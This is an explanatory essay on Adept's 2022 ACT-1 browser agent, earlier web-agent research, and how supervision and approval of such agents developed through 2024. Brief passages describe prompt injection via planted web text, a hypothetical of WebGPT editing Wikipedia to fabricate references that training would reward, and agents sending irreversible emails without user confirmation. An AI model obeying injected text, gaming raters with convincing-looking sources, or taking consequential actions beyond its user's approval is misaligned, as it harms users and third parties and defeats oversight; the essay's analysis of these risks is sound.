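# Adept's ACT-1 Announcement of September 2022 and the Idea of Supervised Software Agents

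## Adept and the plan for an AI teammate before September 2022

ACT-1, short for Action Transformer, was an AI model that operated a web browser in response to typed requests. Adept, a San Francisco startup less than a year old, previewed it on 14 September 2022 in a blog post with demonstration videos. The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input* describes one video in which the model searched a property site for a home in Houston for a family of four with a budget of $600,000. For five months before the preview, Adept had told investors and journalists about a software "collaborator", which it later called a "teammate", that would do office work in the programs people already use.

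### Transformers, foundation models and agents

A Transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It splits its input into small units called tokens (for text, a word or part of a word) and uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much each token should count in interpreting the others. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 is a large Transformer trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, and it writes by repeating that prediction.

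GPT-3 is also a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and then used for many purposes. Codex, another foundation model, is a language model that OpenAI trained further on public code, and it turns plain English into programs.

An agent is an AI system that someone gives a goal and that carries out a series of actions to reach it. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write this down for computers in the standard notation. At time *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ, which takes in every running process. The agent receives only a partial view of that state, the observation *o*ₜ, for instance a screenshot of the window in front. From the observation and the user's instruction *i* it picks an action *a*ₜ out of its action space, the set of things it can do at that moment, such as clicking or pressing a key. The rule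 by which it picks is its policy π, usually a probability distribution over actions:

*a*ₜ ∼ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i* )

The action changes the state, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats until the agent has carried out the instruction or reached its step limit. In practice, the policy also needs some memory, because one screenshot rarely shows what happened on earlier screens.

A model that only writes text can neither observe the software nor act on it. Someone who asks it to file an expense report may get good directions, but the form stays empty, and if the site shows an error, the model never receives it. An instruction like "click the submit button" does nothing until another process turns it into a click at particular screen coordinates, a step that Sager and colleagues call grounding.

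Acting also makes mistakes more serious. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) observed that a single error can ruin the whole sequence of actions in a web task such as booking a flight. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task only about 60% of the time.

### The founders and their pitch

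Adept began work in January 2022, after most of its founding team had left Google near the end of 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022). David Luan, the chief executive, had been head of engineering at OpenAI and then led Google's large-model program. Ashish Vaswani, the chief scientist, was lead author of the 2017 Transformer paper, and Niki Parmar, the chief technology officer, was a co-author. According to Analytics India Magazine, Parmar rose to staff research scientist at Google in four and a half years.

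Adept made its plans public on 26 April 2022, when it announced in a press release a $65 million Series A, an early round of venture funding, led by Greylock and Addition. The individual investors included Howie Liu, the founder of Airtable, whose product was on Adept's list of software to automate, and Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's Autopilot. Greylock said the team had nine people.

Luan wrote the launch post, "Introducing Adept". Jack Clark quoted it in *Import AI 293*, an issue of his AI newsletter, and disclosed that he had worked with Luan at OpenAI and liked him. The post promised "a universal collaborator for every knowledge worker", an overlay on the computer that would use the same tools as its user. A person might ask it to produce the monthly compliance report or draw stairs between two points in a blueprint. Adept expected it to be "a good student and highly coachable",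 and to become "more helpful and aligned with every human interaction".

According to the press release, the technical motive came from the founders' work training ever bigger Transformers at Google, where they had concluded that models like GPT-3 write well but "can't take actions in the digital world". Luan believed that true general intelligence requires Transformers that can act, and he said Adept was training a model to use every software tool and API that people use. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send commands to another. The release also described the product as a path to general intelligence that "puts people in the driver's seat".

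Saam Motamedi, a Greylock partner who sat on Adept's board, wrote in *A Human-Centric Path to AGI* (2022) that some AI companies "are working towards a world where machines outperform humans", whereas Adept believed that machines should work together with humans. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person in every area. Greylock had just invested in Adept, so the essay was promoting Greylock's own investment. It is good evidence of how Adept's backers wanted people to see the company, but not of what the software could do.

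Luan kept to this position. Two years later, on the Latent Space podcast episode *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he objected to definitions of AGI that involve replacing people and said he preferred "a model that can do anything a human can do on a computer". His definition is close to the ones he rejected, because a model that can do anything a person does on a computer can do most of the job of someone who works at one. The employer then decides whether it helps that person or replaces them. The April documents do not discuss this choice.

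The press release and Motamedi's essay are also vague about what the driver can do. Someone in charge of an agent might approve each action in advance, watch and interrupt, or only review the result at the end, and a "coachable" product could work in any of these ways. Neither document uses the words "supervision" or "oversight".

An example that Vaswani gave Tech Brew in May shows why the difference matters. A group of friends wants to see the latest Marvel film. The assistant checks their calendars, picks a convenient option, buys a ticket and emails everyone about it. The purchase and the email are hard to undo, and in Tech Brew's account, nobody confirms either one.

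The same interview gives the fullest early account of how Adept planned to build its AI teammate. The team planned to combine reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error against a reward signal, with training data from instructional videos, message boards and tutorials. A beta version would then collect feedback from users, who the team expected would run into similar problems and make similar requests. Luan distinguished the product from robotic process automation, an established business that automates office routines. There, a client's workers document their workflows and a vendor builds custom software around them. Adept wanted one product for everybody, sold directly to consumers. The company hoped to have its first customers within a year. Vaswani hoped that within three or four years the models would reliably use a very large set of tools and, ideally, have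 millions of users.

Tech Brew's reporter doubted that AI had the common sense for such errands. Vaswani answered that current models "do embody some common sense". The article called this claim controversial, citing the linguist Emily Bender's account of language models as systems that learn patterns from training data and recreate them. Parmar responded to concerns that large models reproduce human biases by saying that Adept was not making "some fun chatbot". She said its training data would mostly concern software tools, and that the team could define and measure the expected output because so much office work consists of common repetitive actions. In her view, this made the foundation "inherently safer to begin with". She had a point about measurement, since it is easier to check whether a chart has the right columns than whether an essay is fair. But her answer concerned what a model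 might absorb from its data. An assistant with access to calendars, payment and email can also do damage by carrying out the wrong action, even if its training data is inoffensive.

### The chart demonstration

By July 2022, Adept had posted a demonstration online of its software working with a basic SQL database (SQL is the standard language for querying tables of data). Kahn (2022) described it in *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, a newsletter for Fortune. The user asked for the name and population of every country, and the software pulled the data into a table. When the user asked for a bar plot, it drew one with far too many countries to read. The user told it to show only the six most populous, and it did, but the country labels overlapped. The user then typed that the x axis was "still a bit hard to read, can you fix that?", and the software angled the labels.

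That final correction impressed Kahn because the user had named a problem and left the remedy to the software. Luan called this teaching the software to "climb the ladder of abstraction". At the bottom, a person spells out each operation. Near the top, in Vaswani's example, a person asks how a company's customers are churning (leaving), and the software analyses the data and writes the report with no further instructions. Luan's test for what belonged on the list was whether one would "shamelessly ask" it of another person on the team.

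Vaswani told Kahn that the software would learn through human feedback as well as from existing text. "Feedback" here can mean a user correcting a task in progress, as with the axis labels, or a developer using people's corrections to train the model to behave better next time. The demonstration contains only the first kind, and nothing in it indicates that the software would angle the labels unprompted the next day. The task was also easy to supervise. Each result appeared on the screen before the next request, the user could see at a glance what was wrong, and a bad chart did no harm. These conditions hold less well for more ambitious tasks like the churn report, which is attractive because nobody has to look at the intermediate steps.

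In August Oracle (2022) announced that Adept was training its model on thousands of Nvidia A100 chips in Oracle's cloud to build a "universal AI teammate" that would give employees an "extra set of hands". Luan said in the release that until then AI models could only read and write text and images, not execute actions. This was a fair description of GPT-3 but wrong about AI in general, as specialists would have known. Luan told Latent Space in 2024 that when Adept started, everybody in the field knew about agents from reinforcement learning, while the general public had "no conception" of them.

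### Computer control before ACT-1

Researchers had been training agents to use web pages for at least five years. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents did tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Karpathy later invested in Adept. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks as questions and demonstrated the answers on real websites, and the researchers stored the web traffic so that an agent could practise on an offline copy. The agents managed a range of tasks, but the researchers conceded in their conclusion that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*). In 2018, Liu and colleagues extended the project's small practice tasks into a benchmark called MiniWoB++, whose tasks range from clicking a button to filling in a flight-booking form.

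In February 2022, a month after Adept began work, a DeepMind team largely closed the gap on that benchmark. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) trained a single agent on 104 MiniWoB++ tasks. The agent received a small image of the screen, the instruction, and the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured list of every element on the page with its text and position. A Transformer combined these inputs. The agent could take ten types of action: doing nothing, seven mouse operations, pressing a key, and entering text from a list that the task supplied.

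The training combined two old methods. In behavioural cloning, the agent learns to imitate recorded human actions; in reinforcement learning, it tries actions and collects reward. The amount of human data was new. The 2017 project had gathered 17 hours of it, and agents trained on that data by cloning alone solved only 5% more tasks than an agent acting at random. Humphreys and colleagues paid 77 people to record more than 2.4 million demonstrations, about 6,300 hours. Using a thousandth of that data gave no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone, but performance kept rising with more data, up to the full set. Training one agent on all the tasks together also worked much better than training a separate agent for each, which suggests that skills carried over between tasks.

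The agent's average score matched the human average, but it scored zero on two tasks. One was a memory game, in which it often missed button flashes because it observed the screen only about twice a second. The other was a command-line exercise, and the researchers could not explain why the agent failed it.

The significance of this result depends on the benchmark. The demonstrations averaged a little over nine seconds each, so the tasks were very short. The goals were given in scripted language, and code checked whether the agent had met them, which the researchers acknowledged left aside "the difficulties of dealing with human intent, language, and preferences". The agent also relied heavily on the DOM, a structured description of what is on the screen that real software does not always provide. Without it, performance fell by 75%.

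By the time Adept showed ACT-1, an agent that used a Transformer had already turned written instructions into clicks and keystrokes, and OpenAI's WebGPT had used a language model to search the web and follow links through a text-only browser. The idea of coaching agents also already existed. Humphreys and colleagues ended their paper by hoping for a "virtuous cycle" in which agents assist people, people give feedback on the failures, and the agents improve. Adept's own contribution would have to be in handling what MiniWoB++ left out, which was requests in a user's own words and commercial software not built as a test.

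Adept also bet early on large general models. Sager and colleagues place the field's turn from reinforcement learning to foundation models at the arrival of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released more than two months after the ACT-1 preview. But DeepMind was well ahead on measurement. Its team published a score for each of the 104 tasks beside the human score, while Kahn described only one successful session with a database and gave no count of failed attempts.

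## What the ACT-1 post showed, predicted and said about harm

Adept's blog post of 14 September, *ACT-1* (2022), described six demonstrations on video but, like the July chart session, included no measurements. Luan told Latent Space in 2024 that the core question behind ACT-1 was whether one could teach a large model to operate a computer at all. The successful videos are good evidence that one could, but they are poor evidence about reliability, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly, because viewers cannot tell how many attempts came before the one on screen.

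### The loop and the search for a house

Adept connected ACT-1 to Chrome through a browser extension that let the model observe web pages and act on them. The model observed a custom "rendering" of the viewport, the part of a page visible in the window. Adept said this rendering was meant to work across websites but did not otherwise explain its format. The action space was the set of elements available on the page, such as buttons, links and text boxes, and the model could click, type and scroll.

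In the notation for agents, *i* is the typed request, *o*ₜ is the rendering, and *a*ₜ is an operation on one element, such as clicking a button, so the set of possible actions changes with every page. Choosing an element from a list is easier than pointing at screen coordinates, since the extension presumably had each element's location. DeepMind's agent had used a similar list, the DOM. Adept did not say whether ACT-1 had any memory of earlier pages.

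The house search used Redfin, a site that lists homes for sale. The user typed "Find me a house in Houston that works for a family of 4", according to NoypiGeeks, and added a budget of 600K. Adept published no log of the model's actions, so the middle steps below are an inference from the request, the result and the general loop.

1. The user types the request into the extension's text box. (Documented.)
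2. The extension renders the visible part of the page and passes it to ACT-1 with the request. (Documented as the general mechanism.)
3. ACT-1 picks the location box and types "Houston". (Inferred.)
4. Redfin loads a page of Houston homes, the extension renders that page, and ACT-1 sets the maximum price to $600,000. (Inferred.)
5. The page changes again, and ACT-1 sets a minimum number of bedrooms. (Inferred, and less certain than the price, because the request does not mention bedrooms.)
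6. Redfin lists homes that fit, and ACT-1 stops. (The search is documented. How the model decides that it has finished is not.)

The hard part is "works for a family of 4", because Redfin has no such filter. The model has to turn the phrase into settings that the site offers, and one family of four would be happy with two bedrooms while another needs four and a school nearby. A wrong guess does little harm because the user can see and change the filters, and the search affects nobody else.

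### The other demonstrations

The Salesforce demonstration was more consequential because companies use Salesforce to keep customer records, and a wrong record stays in a shared database until somebody finds it. Adept wrote that a single sentence could now do what might ordinarily take ten or more clicks. NoypiGeeks describes ACT-1 creating records in this kind of software.

Adept used spreadsheets to show that the model could draw on general knowledge and work out from context what a user meant. In a spreadsheet example of correction, according to The Decoder, ACT-1 added a column with an error, the user typed a hint about the right function, and ACT-1 fixed the column. Adept called the model "highly coachable" and wrote that it could correct mistakes after one piece of human feedback, "becoming more useful with each interaction". That last phrase implies that ACT-1 retains what it learns,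 but the video, like the July session, shows a repair within one task. Adept did not explain whether ACT-1 kept the hint or whether engineers later trained the model on it.

In another video, ACT-1 answered a spoken question by looking it up on Wikipedia. According to gstsdn (2022), a team member who posts on Twitter under that name, the model had to search for Star Wars, pick the film from the results, find that Mark Hamill plays Luke, and then look for Hamill's age. The team member said that looking things up "stops the model from having to make stuff up", and that later models might consult a program's documentation when they got confused during a task.

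The first of those claims was too strong, and there was already evidence against it. WebGPT, OpenAI's text-based browsing model, also looked things up, but Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) reported in *WebGPT* that it still made mistakes when it paraphrased or combined what it had read, and sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. It did better than GPT-3 without a browser, but worse than people.

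In the remaining demonstration, ACT-1 searched Craigslist, a classified advertising site, for a refrigerator under $1,000 and then contacted the seller through Gmail. Adept presented this as proof that the model could work across programs, since most office tasks involve more than one.

### What Adept left out

Adept called ACT-1 a "large-scale Transformer" but did not disclose its size, training data, training method, any success rate or any example of a task it failed to complete. OpenAI had disclosed far more about WebGPT nine months earlier. Nakano and colleagues gave the sizes of their three models, from 760 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and said they had trained them on about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They also printed an answer to a randomly chosen question, and reported that people preferred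 the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

Adept promised "an upcoming technical post" with much more detail, but none of the twelve posts in its blog index as of December 2024 fits that description. The next post after ACT-1, from January 2023, is about a faster way to compute attention over long sequences, and the later technical posts are about training hardware and other models. Adept may have published the details elsewhere or taken a post down.

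Adept disclosed that it had sped up the videos, but not by how much. It expected future systems to respond with a delay "largely imperceptible to humans". That would make the product more pleasant to use but harder to supervise by watching. A user can interrupt a slow agent between two clicks, but a fast one may send an email before the user has read the draft, so the user can only prevent a mistake if the software stops and waits.

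### General intelligence and the four predictions

Adept defined general intelligence as a system able to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". It called a foundation model trained on every existing software tool, API and web app a practical path to that goal, and ACT-1 its first step. One can test a system against this definition task by task, but the definition omits how well or how dependably the system must do those tasks. It also overstates how much of the problem is operating software, since an accountant differs from a novice mostly in knowing which figures to enter.

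The post then made four predictions for "a few years from now":

- People would do most of their computing in natural language, and today's graphical interfaces, with their buttons and menus, would seem as archaic as landline phones.
- Beginners would become power users without training.
- Models would read the manuals and help pages, and people would no longer need to.
- AI "as our teammate" would speed up breakthroughs in all fields, including drug design and engineering.

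None of these predictions has a date. The one about interfaces is the easiest to check, at least in principle, because one could count how people give commands. Nobody can observe how fast drug design would have moved without the models, so the prediction about breakthroughs is the hardest to check.

The predictions about beginners and manuals also have a consequence for supervision that Adept did not discuss. The Algorithmic Bridge's *ACT-1*, a 2022 newsletter essay on the announcement, argued that someone who hands a job to ACT-1 because they don't know how to use Excel cannot tell whether ACT-1 did it properly. This is too strong as a general claim, because people can often judge work that they could not have done. Anybody would notice a negative house price, but they would be less likely to notice a profit column that leaves out shipping costs. If beginners also stop reading the manual,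 they lose one of the few ways they had of finding such mistakes.

### The paragraph on harm

Near the end of the post, Adept wrote three sentences about harm. It acknowledged that systems like ACT-1 could cause harm "if misused or misaligned with user preferences". Misuse means a person uses the system to do harm, for instance by having it send thousands of Craigslist sellers a fake offer. Misalignment with user preferences means the system does something other than what its user wants, such as writing to the wrong seller.

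A third source of harm is the web page itself. ACT-1 read pages written by strangers, and a stranger can plant text that makes a language model ignore its original instructions. *Import AI 303* (Clark, 2022) reported on this attack, called prompt injection, in the same issue that covered the ACT-1 post, five days after the post appeared. People had only recently begun to share such attacks on GPT-3, so it would be harsh to blame Adept for leaving them out. The gap is clearer in hindsight. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published for its browser agent, sorts the risks by whether the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned".

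Adept's next sentence set a goal of building "a company with large-scale human feedback at the center". It said it would evaluate models on how well they satisfied user preferences, and would keep doing so as the product became more "load-bearing", meaning that people relied on it more. Adept committed to measuring this but gave no threshold below which it would hold a model back. A measurement taken after a task also doesn't help the person whose task went wrong.

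User satisfaction is also an incomplete measure of harm. It leaves out everyone except the user. Someone who uses the agent to send a fake offer to thousands of sellers may be delighted with it, and the better it works, the more it harms the sellers. The measure also misses errors that the user does not notice, and training on approval can teach a model to give answers that only look right. Nakano and colleagues found that the people rating WebGPT's answers struggled to spot subtle fabrications. They added that their procedure gave the model an incentive to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references reflected the evidence poorly.

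Luan later offered a partial answer to the worry about hidden errors. He told Latent Space that when an agent fails, it often breaks down without producing a wrong result, and a person can then take over. That is true of some failures, but in OpenAI's tests Operator also produced several wrong results, including a medication reminder set for the wrong date. A user could easily rate that task a success and discover the mistake later.

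Adept's last sentence on harm was about misuse, which it planned to combat with "machine learning techniques and careful, staged deployment". It didn't name the techniques, which could have included training the model to refuse certain requests or using a second model to screen them. OpenAI later took the first approach with Operator, which refused 97% of the requests for illicit activity in an internal test. Staged deployment means releasing a system to successively wider groups while watching for problems. Adept didn't describe any stages or a rule for moving from one to the next, both of which such a plan needs. It also proposed staged deployment only for misuse, although a small first release would expose ordinary mistakes just as well.

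### Requesting, correcting and approving

In tasks like these, a person can make the request, correct the result, or approve an action before the agent takes it. The ACT-1 demonstrations include requests and, in the spreadsheet example, a correction, but Adept did not describe approval. It said the user only had to type a command and ACT-1 would handle the rest.

Adept expected that ACT-1 would in future ask "for clarifications about what we want", which was the closest thing to a check in advance. Such questions would have helped in the example of the family of four. But an agent can understand exactly what the user wants and still draft a bad email, and approval applies to the particular email while a clarifying question only establishes what the user wants.

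Correcting the spreadsheet column afterwards was enough because the user could see the mistake and ACT-1 could undo it. But the user cannot take back a message once a Craigslist seller has read it. If the message offers the wrong price, or agrees to collect the refrigerator when the user is away, the user can only apologize. The Decoder's description of the demonstration does not mention the user confirming the message. The software may have had a confirmation step, but Adept did not draw attention to it.

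The Operator tests give an idea of how often this would matter. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient. OpenAI then had the model ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and estimated that this reduced the risk by about 90%. Operator was a different and much later model, so these figures can't be used to estimate ACT-1's error rate, but they show that a competent agent makes some mistakes that can't be fully corrected afterwards.

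Adept could have added approval without a better model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose how much an agent does without its user, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. The paper distinguishes five roles for the user, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who can only switch the agent off. The fourth role, the approver, gets involved only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential.

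Requiring users to approve actions has its own problems, which may help explain why a company would leave it out of a preview. If ACT-1 had asked permission for every click, it would have saved the user little work. If it asked only about important actions, it would have to recognise which actions were important, which Feng and colleagues consider difficult to do reliably. They also warn that users who lose interest may approve whatever appears.

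Even an attentive user may not have the relevant information on the screen. *SEAM* (2026) stopped agents at the last page before submission and asked them whether to submit or stop, which reduced the share of harmful actions they confirmed by 5 to 12 percentage points. The reduction was 17 to 27 points when the fact that made the action harmful was on that page, but the question made almost no difference when the agents had read that fact several steps earlier, in an email. A person would probably have the same trouble. If the advertisement noted that the refrigerator needed repair, a user who was shown only the draft message would not know that.

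Adept was not unusual in leaving approval out. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents still typically ran a task from start to finish, with users inspecting only the final result.

### WebGPT and the risks of live web access

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI had already considered the risks to users and other people when a language model uses the live web. For example, if WebGPT could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. No human would need to demonstrate this. If the model stumbled on it during reinforcement learning and raters liked the resulting answers, training would probably reinforce it.

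The WebGPT paper judged the model's risk to be very low because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and was nowhere near capable enough to get around those limits. The paper still argued that the burden of proving a model safe should rise with its capabilities before anyone gives it access to the web, even during training. It suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its situation early on.

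The first of these reasons did not apply to ACT-1, which, unlike WebGPT, could type into forms. It created Salesforce records and sent email. The second reason probably still applied. Nothing in the videos suggests a model capable of scheming to edit Wikipedia, and the likely harms in 2022 were ordinary mistakes and spam. Adept did not disclose how it trained ACT-1, so it is impossible to judge whether the training could have reinforced such a trick. Adept gave its model wider access than OpenAI had given WebGPT, and published less about the risks.

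Genre explains some of this. Nakano and colleagues were writing a research paper, in which readers expect a discussion of risks, while Adept was previewing a product and hiring staff. But OpenAI also published a short announcement of WebGPT, which ended with a hiring notice as Adept's did, and still included a section on the risks of deployment and training. OpenAI warned that citations could lend false authority to a model that still made basic errors, and that even searching and following links can have side effects. It was about as vague as Adept on remedies, saying that it was "working on establishing internal safeguards" but not describing them.

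## How the post was received, and how Adept came to describe supervision, 2022 to 2024

Few early readers discussed Adept's paragraph on harm. The Decoder reported the demonstrations and predictions but not that paragraph. It counted learning from human feedback among ACT-1's most interesting features and gave the spreadsheet correction as the example.

Clark wrote in his newsletter that an AI that takes multi-step actions with a computer is "exactly the kind of AI" that people in AI safety worry about. As a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI safety and research company, he knew those people well. He went on to quote Adept's plans for human feedback and staged deployment without judging them.

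The people he had in mind hardly reacted. On LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often write, a contributor named Daniel linked to the announcement and called ACT-1 "just a cool demo", not much better than WebGPT and no surprise. One reader replied that ACT-1 had access to the user's browser, which should give it many more opportunities for malicious actions. This was the better argument, since ACT-1, unlike WebGPT, could send email. Another reader wanted to reopen the debate on AI boxing, or keeping an AI cut off from the outside world. Others discussed whether interface design was still a sensible career.

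The Effective Altruism Forum had even less. Adept comes up there in a comment on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer about a model DeepMind had trained on 604 tasks. The comment predates ACT-1. Its writer doubted that Gato's modest results would discourage Adept, which planned to train a far larger model on far more varied data.

Academic researchers used the post mainly as an example. The most substantial case is from 2023. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Chan, Salganik and colleagues, identifies four characteristics that make a system more of an agent: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a human in between, it acts as if it had an objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over time. Daniel's comparison with WebGPT missed the second characteristic, which the paper calls directness of impact. A person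 reads WebGPT's answer before anything happens, whereas a Craigslist seller may be the first person to read ACT-1's email.

Chan and colleagues wrote that ACT-1 "purportedly" could do an arbitrary task on a computer, such as buying an item online. Adept had claimed only that it was making great progress towards arbitrary tasks, and its shopping video ended with a message to a seller rather than a purchase. Chan and colleagues also named ACT-1 as one of the most agentic systems then in development. They did not predict anything much more agentic soon, but they expected more data and computing power to be enough for appreciable gains.

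*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also lists the post in its references. In April 2024, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cited it in the opening paragraph of *OSWorld*, which presents a benchmark of tasks on real computers, for the idea that digital agents could "revolutionize how we interact with computer environments". The post would have been hard to cite for anything other than a possibility, since Adept had published no measurements.

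The post is better described as an announcement than as a manifesto. Its four predictions read like part of a manifesto, but Adept filed the post under "Announcements", put the videos under the heading "Capability preview" and ended with a link for job applicants. None of these early readers used the word "manifesto", and Luan later called ACT-1 a demo. Calling the post one would also imply that Adept had set out principles for supervising agents in September 2022, which it had not.

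Some commentators treated ACT-1 as an early sign of something larger. In *The Near Future of AI is Action-Driven* (November 2022), John McDonnell argued that the most exciting uses of language models would come from letting them choose actions, and that the result would look "a lot like AGI". He listed Adept's model among the early steps. His main example was a hypothetical customer-service agent. A client wants to cancel a meal kit that ships in two days, but the company requires at least three days' notice. The agent looks up the policy and the date, refers the case to a human and tells the client. A person decides the difficult case only because the agent recognised it as difficult, and nobody reads the agent's message before the client does.

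In a postscript, McDonnell said he was no expert on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, but he told anyone building such agents to learn about the risks early. The blog New Savanna placed his thesis beside Adept's predictions and its paragraph on harm, without comment.

### Romero's objection

In his Algorithmic Bridge essay on ACT-1, Alberto Romero gave much more thought to trust. He agreed with Adept that the model would be most useful for work its user didn't know how to do, but objected that the user would then have no good way to deal with its mistakes.

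Suppose someone has data to organise and can't use Excel. They may trust ACT-1 blindly, as Romero thought people foolishly do all the time, and come to depend on an untrustworthy system. If they are wary, they can't tell whether the result is right without working through the task themselves, which "ruins the very utility of the system" and is sometimes beyond them. They could also refuse to use ACT-1, but Romero feared that society might come to rely on such software as heavily as it does on smartphones.

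He anticipated the reply that people already trust many things they don't understand, such as planes. He answered that engineers build planes to a standard of reliability that deep learning systems don't meet. Until those systems meet it, he wrote, ACT-1 is an expensive tool for tasks that people can already do, and people would often have to redo its work.

Some evidence supports the claim about blind trust. Chan and colleagues cite 2016 experiments in which people in emergencies followed robots into further danger, apparently because they assumed the designers were capable and responsible.

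The part about checking depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand and two minutes to check. Delegating 100 such tasks and checking every one takes 200 minutes instead of 1,000, plus the time to redo the failures. If each check takes nine minutes, delegating is hardly worthwhile. Checking everything therefore removes the benefit only when it is nearly as much work as doing the task. This assumes the user is able to check, and Romero's objection still holds for users who can't.

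Romero also worried that typed requests are ambiguous. Unlike a line of Python, which has one meaning, a typed request leaves out most of its context, and ACT-1 had no information about why the user wanted the Houston house. Romero thought the model would have to guess or give up. He overlooked that it could request clarification, which Adept had said it expected ACT-1 to do in future. He did consider limiting such systems to tasks that need no context, but thought this would probably make them too narrow to be useful. A reader of the essay was more hopeful, guessing that a few operations, such as creating a profit column, make up most of what people do in spreadsheets.

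### Workflows and "human-in-the-loop supervision"

Adept's next public agent was much closer to that reader's idea. On 9 November 2023, in *Introducing Adept Experiments*, Adept (2023) opened access to Workflows, a browser tool that users configured in plain language. The company had learned that the most valuable tasks were specific to a person's job or employer, so it had users teach the agent their own procedures. The tool stored each procedure as a series of actions, such as clicking and typing, and the agent ran it on request. Its model, ACT-2, worked from the pixels on the screen and acted through coordinates and keystrokes, so it could also operate pages that give software no usable list of buttons and text boxes.

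In April 2022 Adept promised to put people "in the driver's seat" but did not describe how they would control the software. It used the phrase again nearly fourteen months after the ACT-1 post, this time with a description of the controls. The agent asked the user for any information it needed. It then performed the actions one at a time if the user was creating or testing a workflow, or ran them all automatically with each step visible. Adept said it shared "the community's concerns about the safety of fully autonomous agents" and had therefore designed the product for "human-in-the-loop supervision". It had made no such commitment in the ACT-1 post.

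Showing each step helps a supervisor only if they are watching. In Adept's first example, a recruiter clicks a button, and the agent moves a candidate to the next interview round and asks when they are available. Adept noted that the agent could do this "in a background tab while the recruiter moves on to other work". If the agent picks the wrong candidate, the recruiter will probably learn of the mistake from the candidate. Adept did not describe any pause before an automatic run sends a message.

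Another example comes close to answering Romero. A new store manager who doesn't know all of Shopify, a program for running online shops, uses Adept to create discount codes by a method that a more experienced colleague has taught it. The manager no longer has to judge whether the method is right, because the colleague has already done so. This improves on the 2022 promise that beginners would need no training, but it covers only the procedures that a colleague has taught. The manager may still fail to notice when a particular run goes wrong, for instance if the code also applies to products already on sale.

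### What "above 95%" could mean

Adept reported reliability above 95% for enterprise customers who worked directly with it on their workflows. It didn't claim this for the public tool, which it said often needed careful prompting and worked better on some sites than others. It didn't say whether the figure referred to single steps or whole workflows, or how many runs it counted.

The difference is large. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. To complete the whole task with probability *R*, the agent needs *p* = *R*^(1/*n*) on each step. The table uses 95% as an example.

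| Steps in the task | Task success if each step succeeds 95% of the time | Success needed on each step for 95% on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |

In practice, steps are not independent. An agent that notices a mistake can try again, which raises the success rate, and one confusing page can spoil several steps in a row. Even allowing for this, 95% per step would make a poor product for a ten-step job, while 95% per task would be a considerable achievement for 2023. Adept's customers presumably cared about whole tasks, so the figure is more likely to be per task.

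### Workers as supervisors

Luan gave a fuller account of supervision to Latent Space in 2024. He described Adept as an enterprise company that put reliability above everything else. He said that searching Redfin for a house had become a standard agent demo, but that many of the demos since ACT-1 worked only 60% of the time. He gave that figure in conversation, and it matches the ten-step figure in the table only by coincidence. He said companies can't use anything that isn't "in the nines of reliability", which normally means 99%, 99.9% or better. Adept published a figure of "above 95%", which isn't enough to establish that it had reached that level.

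One customer's workflow ended with a real truck driving somewhere. The host asked whether the truck just showed up or whether people checked in along the way. Luan replied with a general description of how customers used Adept, without returning to the truck example.

In that description, workers become supervisors instead of doing every part of a job themselves. They have several runs going at once and can open any of them to see the steps the agent took. If a run fails and visibly stops partway, they finish it by hand.

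How much work this saves depends on how many failed tasks look like successes. If an agent does 100 tasks at 95% reliability per task, again as an illustration, five will fail on average. If all five stop visibly, the supervisor inspects five. If all five look like successes, the supervisor has to check all 100 to find them. If four stop and one doesn't, the supervisor deals with the four and must still check the other 96 to find the last one. The supervisor therefore saves little checking unless nearly all failures stop visibly, or unless the company can accept about one wrong result in a hundred. It can probably accept a misfiled sales lead. An invoice error is more serious, and an agent that misreads the total can still click every button correctly, so the task would look like a success.

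Software can do some of this checking. For each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, Xie and colleagues wrote a script that inspects the result, for example to see whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, rather than relying on the agent's declaration that it had finished. A company could likewise compare each invoice with its purchase order and send only the mismatches to a person. But somebody who knows the job has to design those checks. Xie and colleagues needed nine people with computer science backgrounds and 134 evaluation functions.

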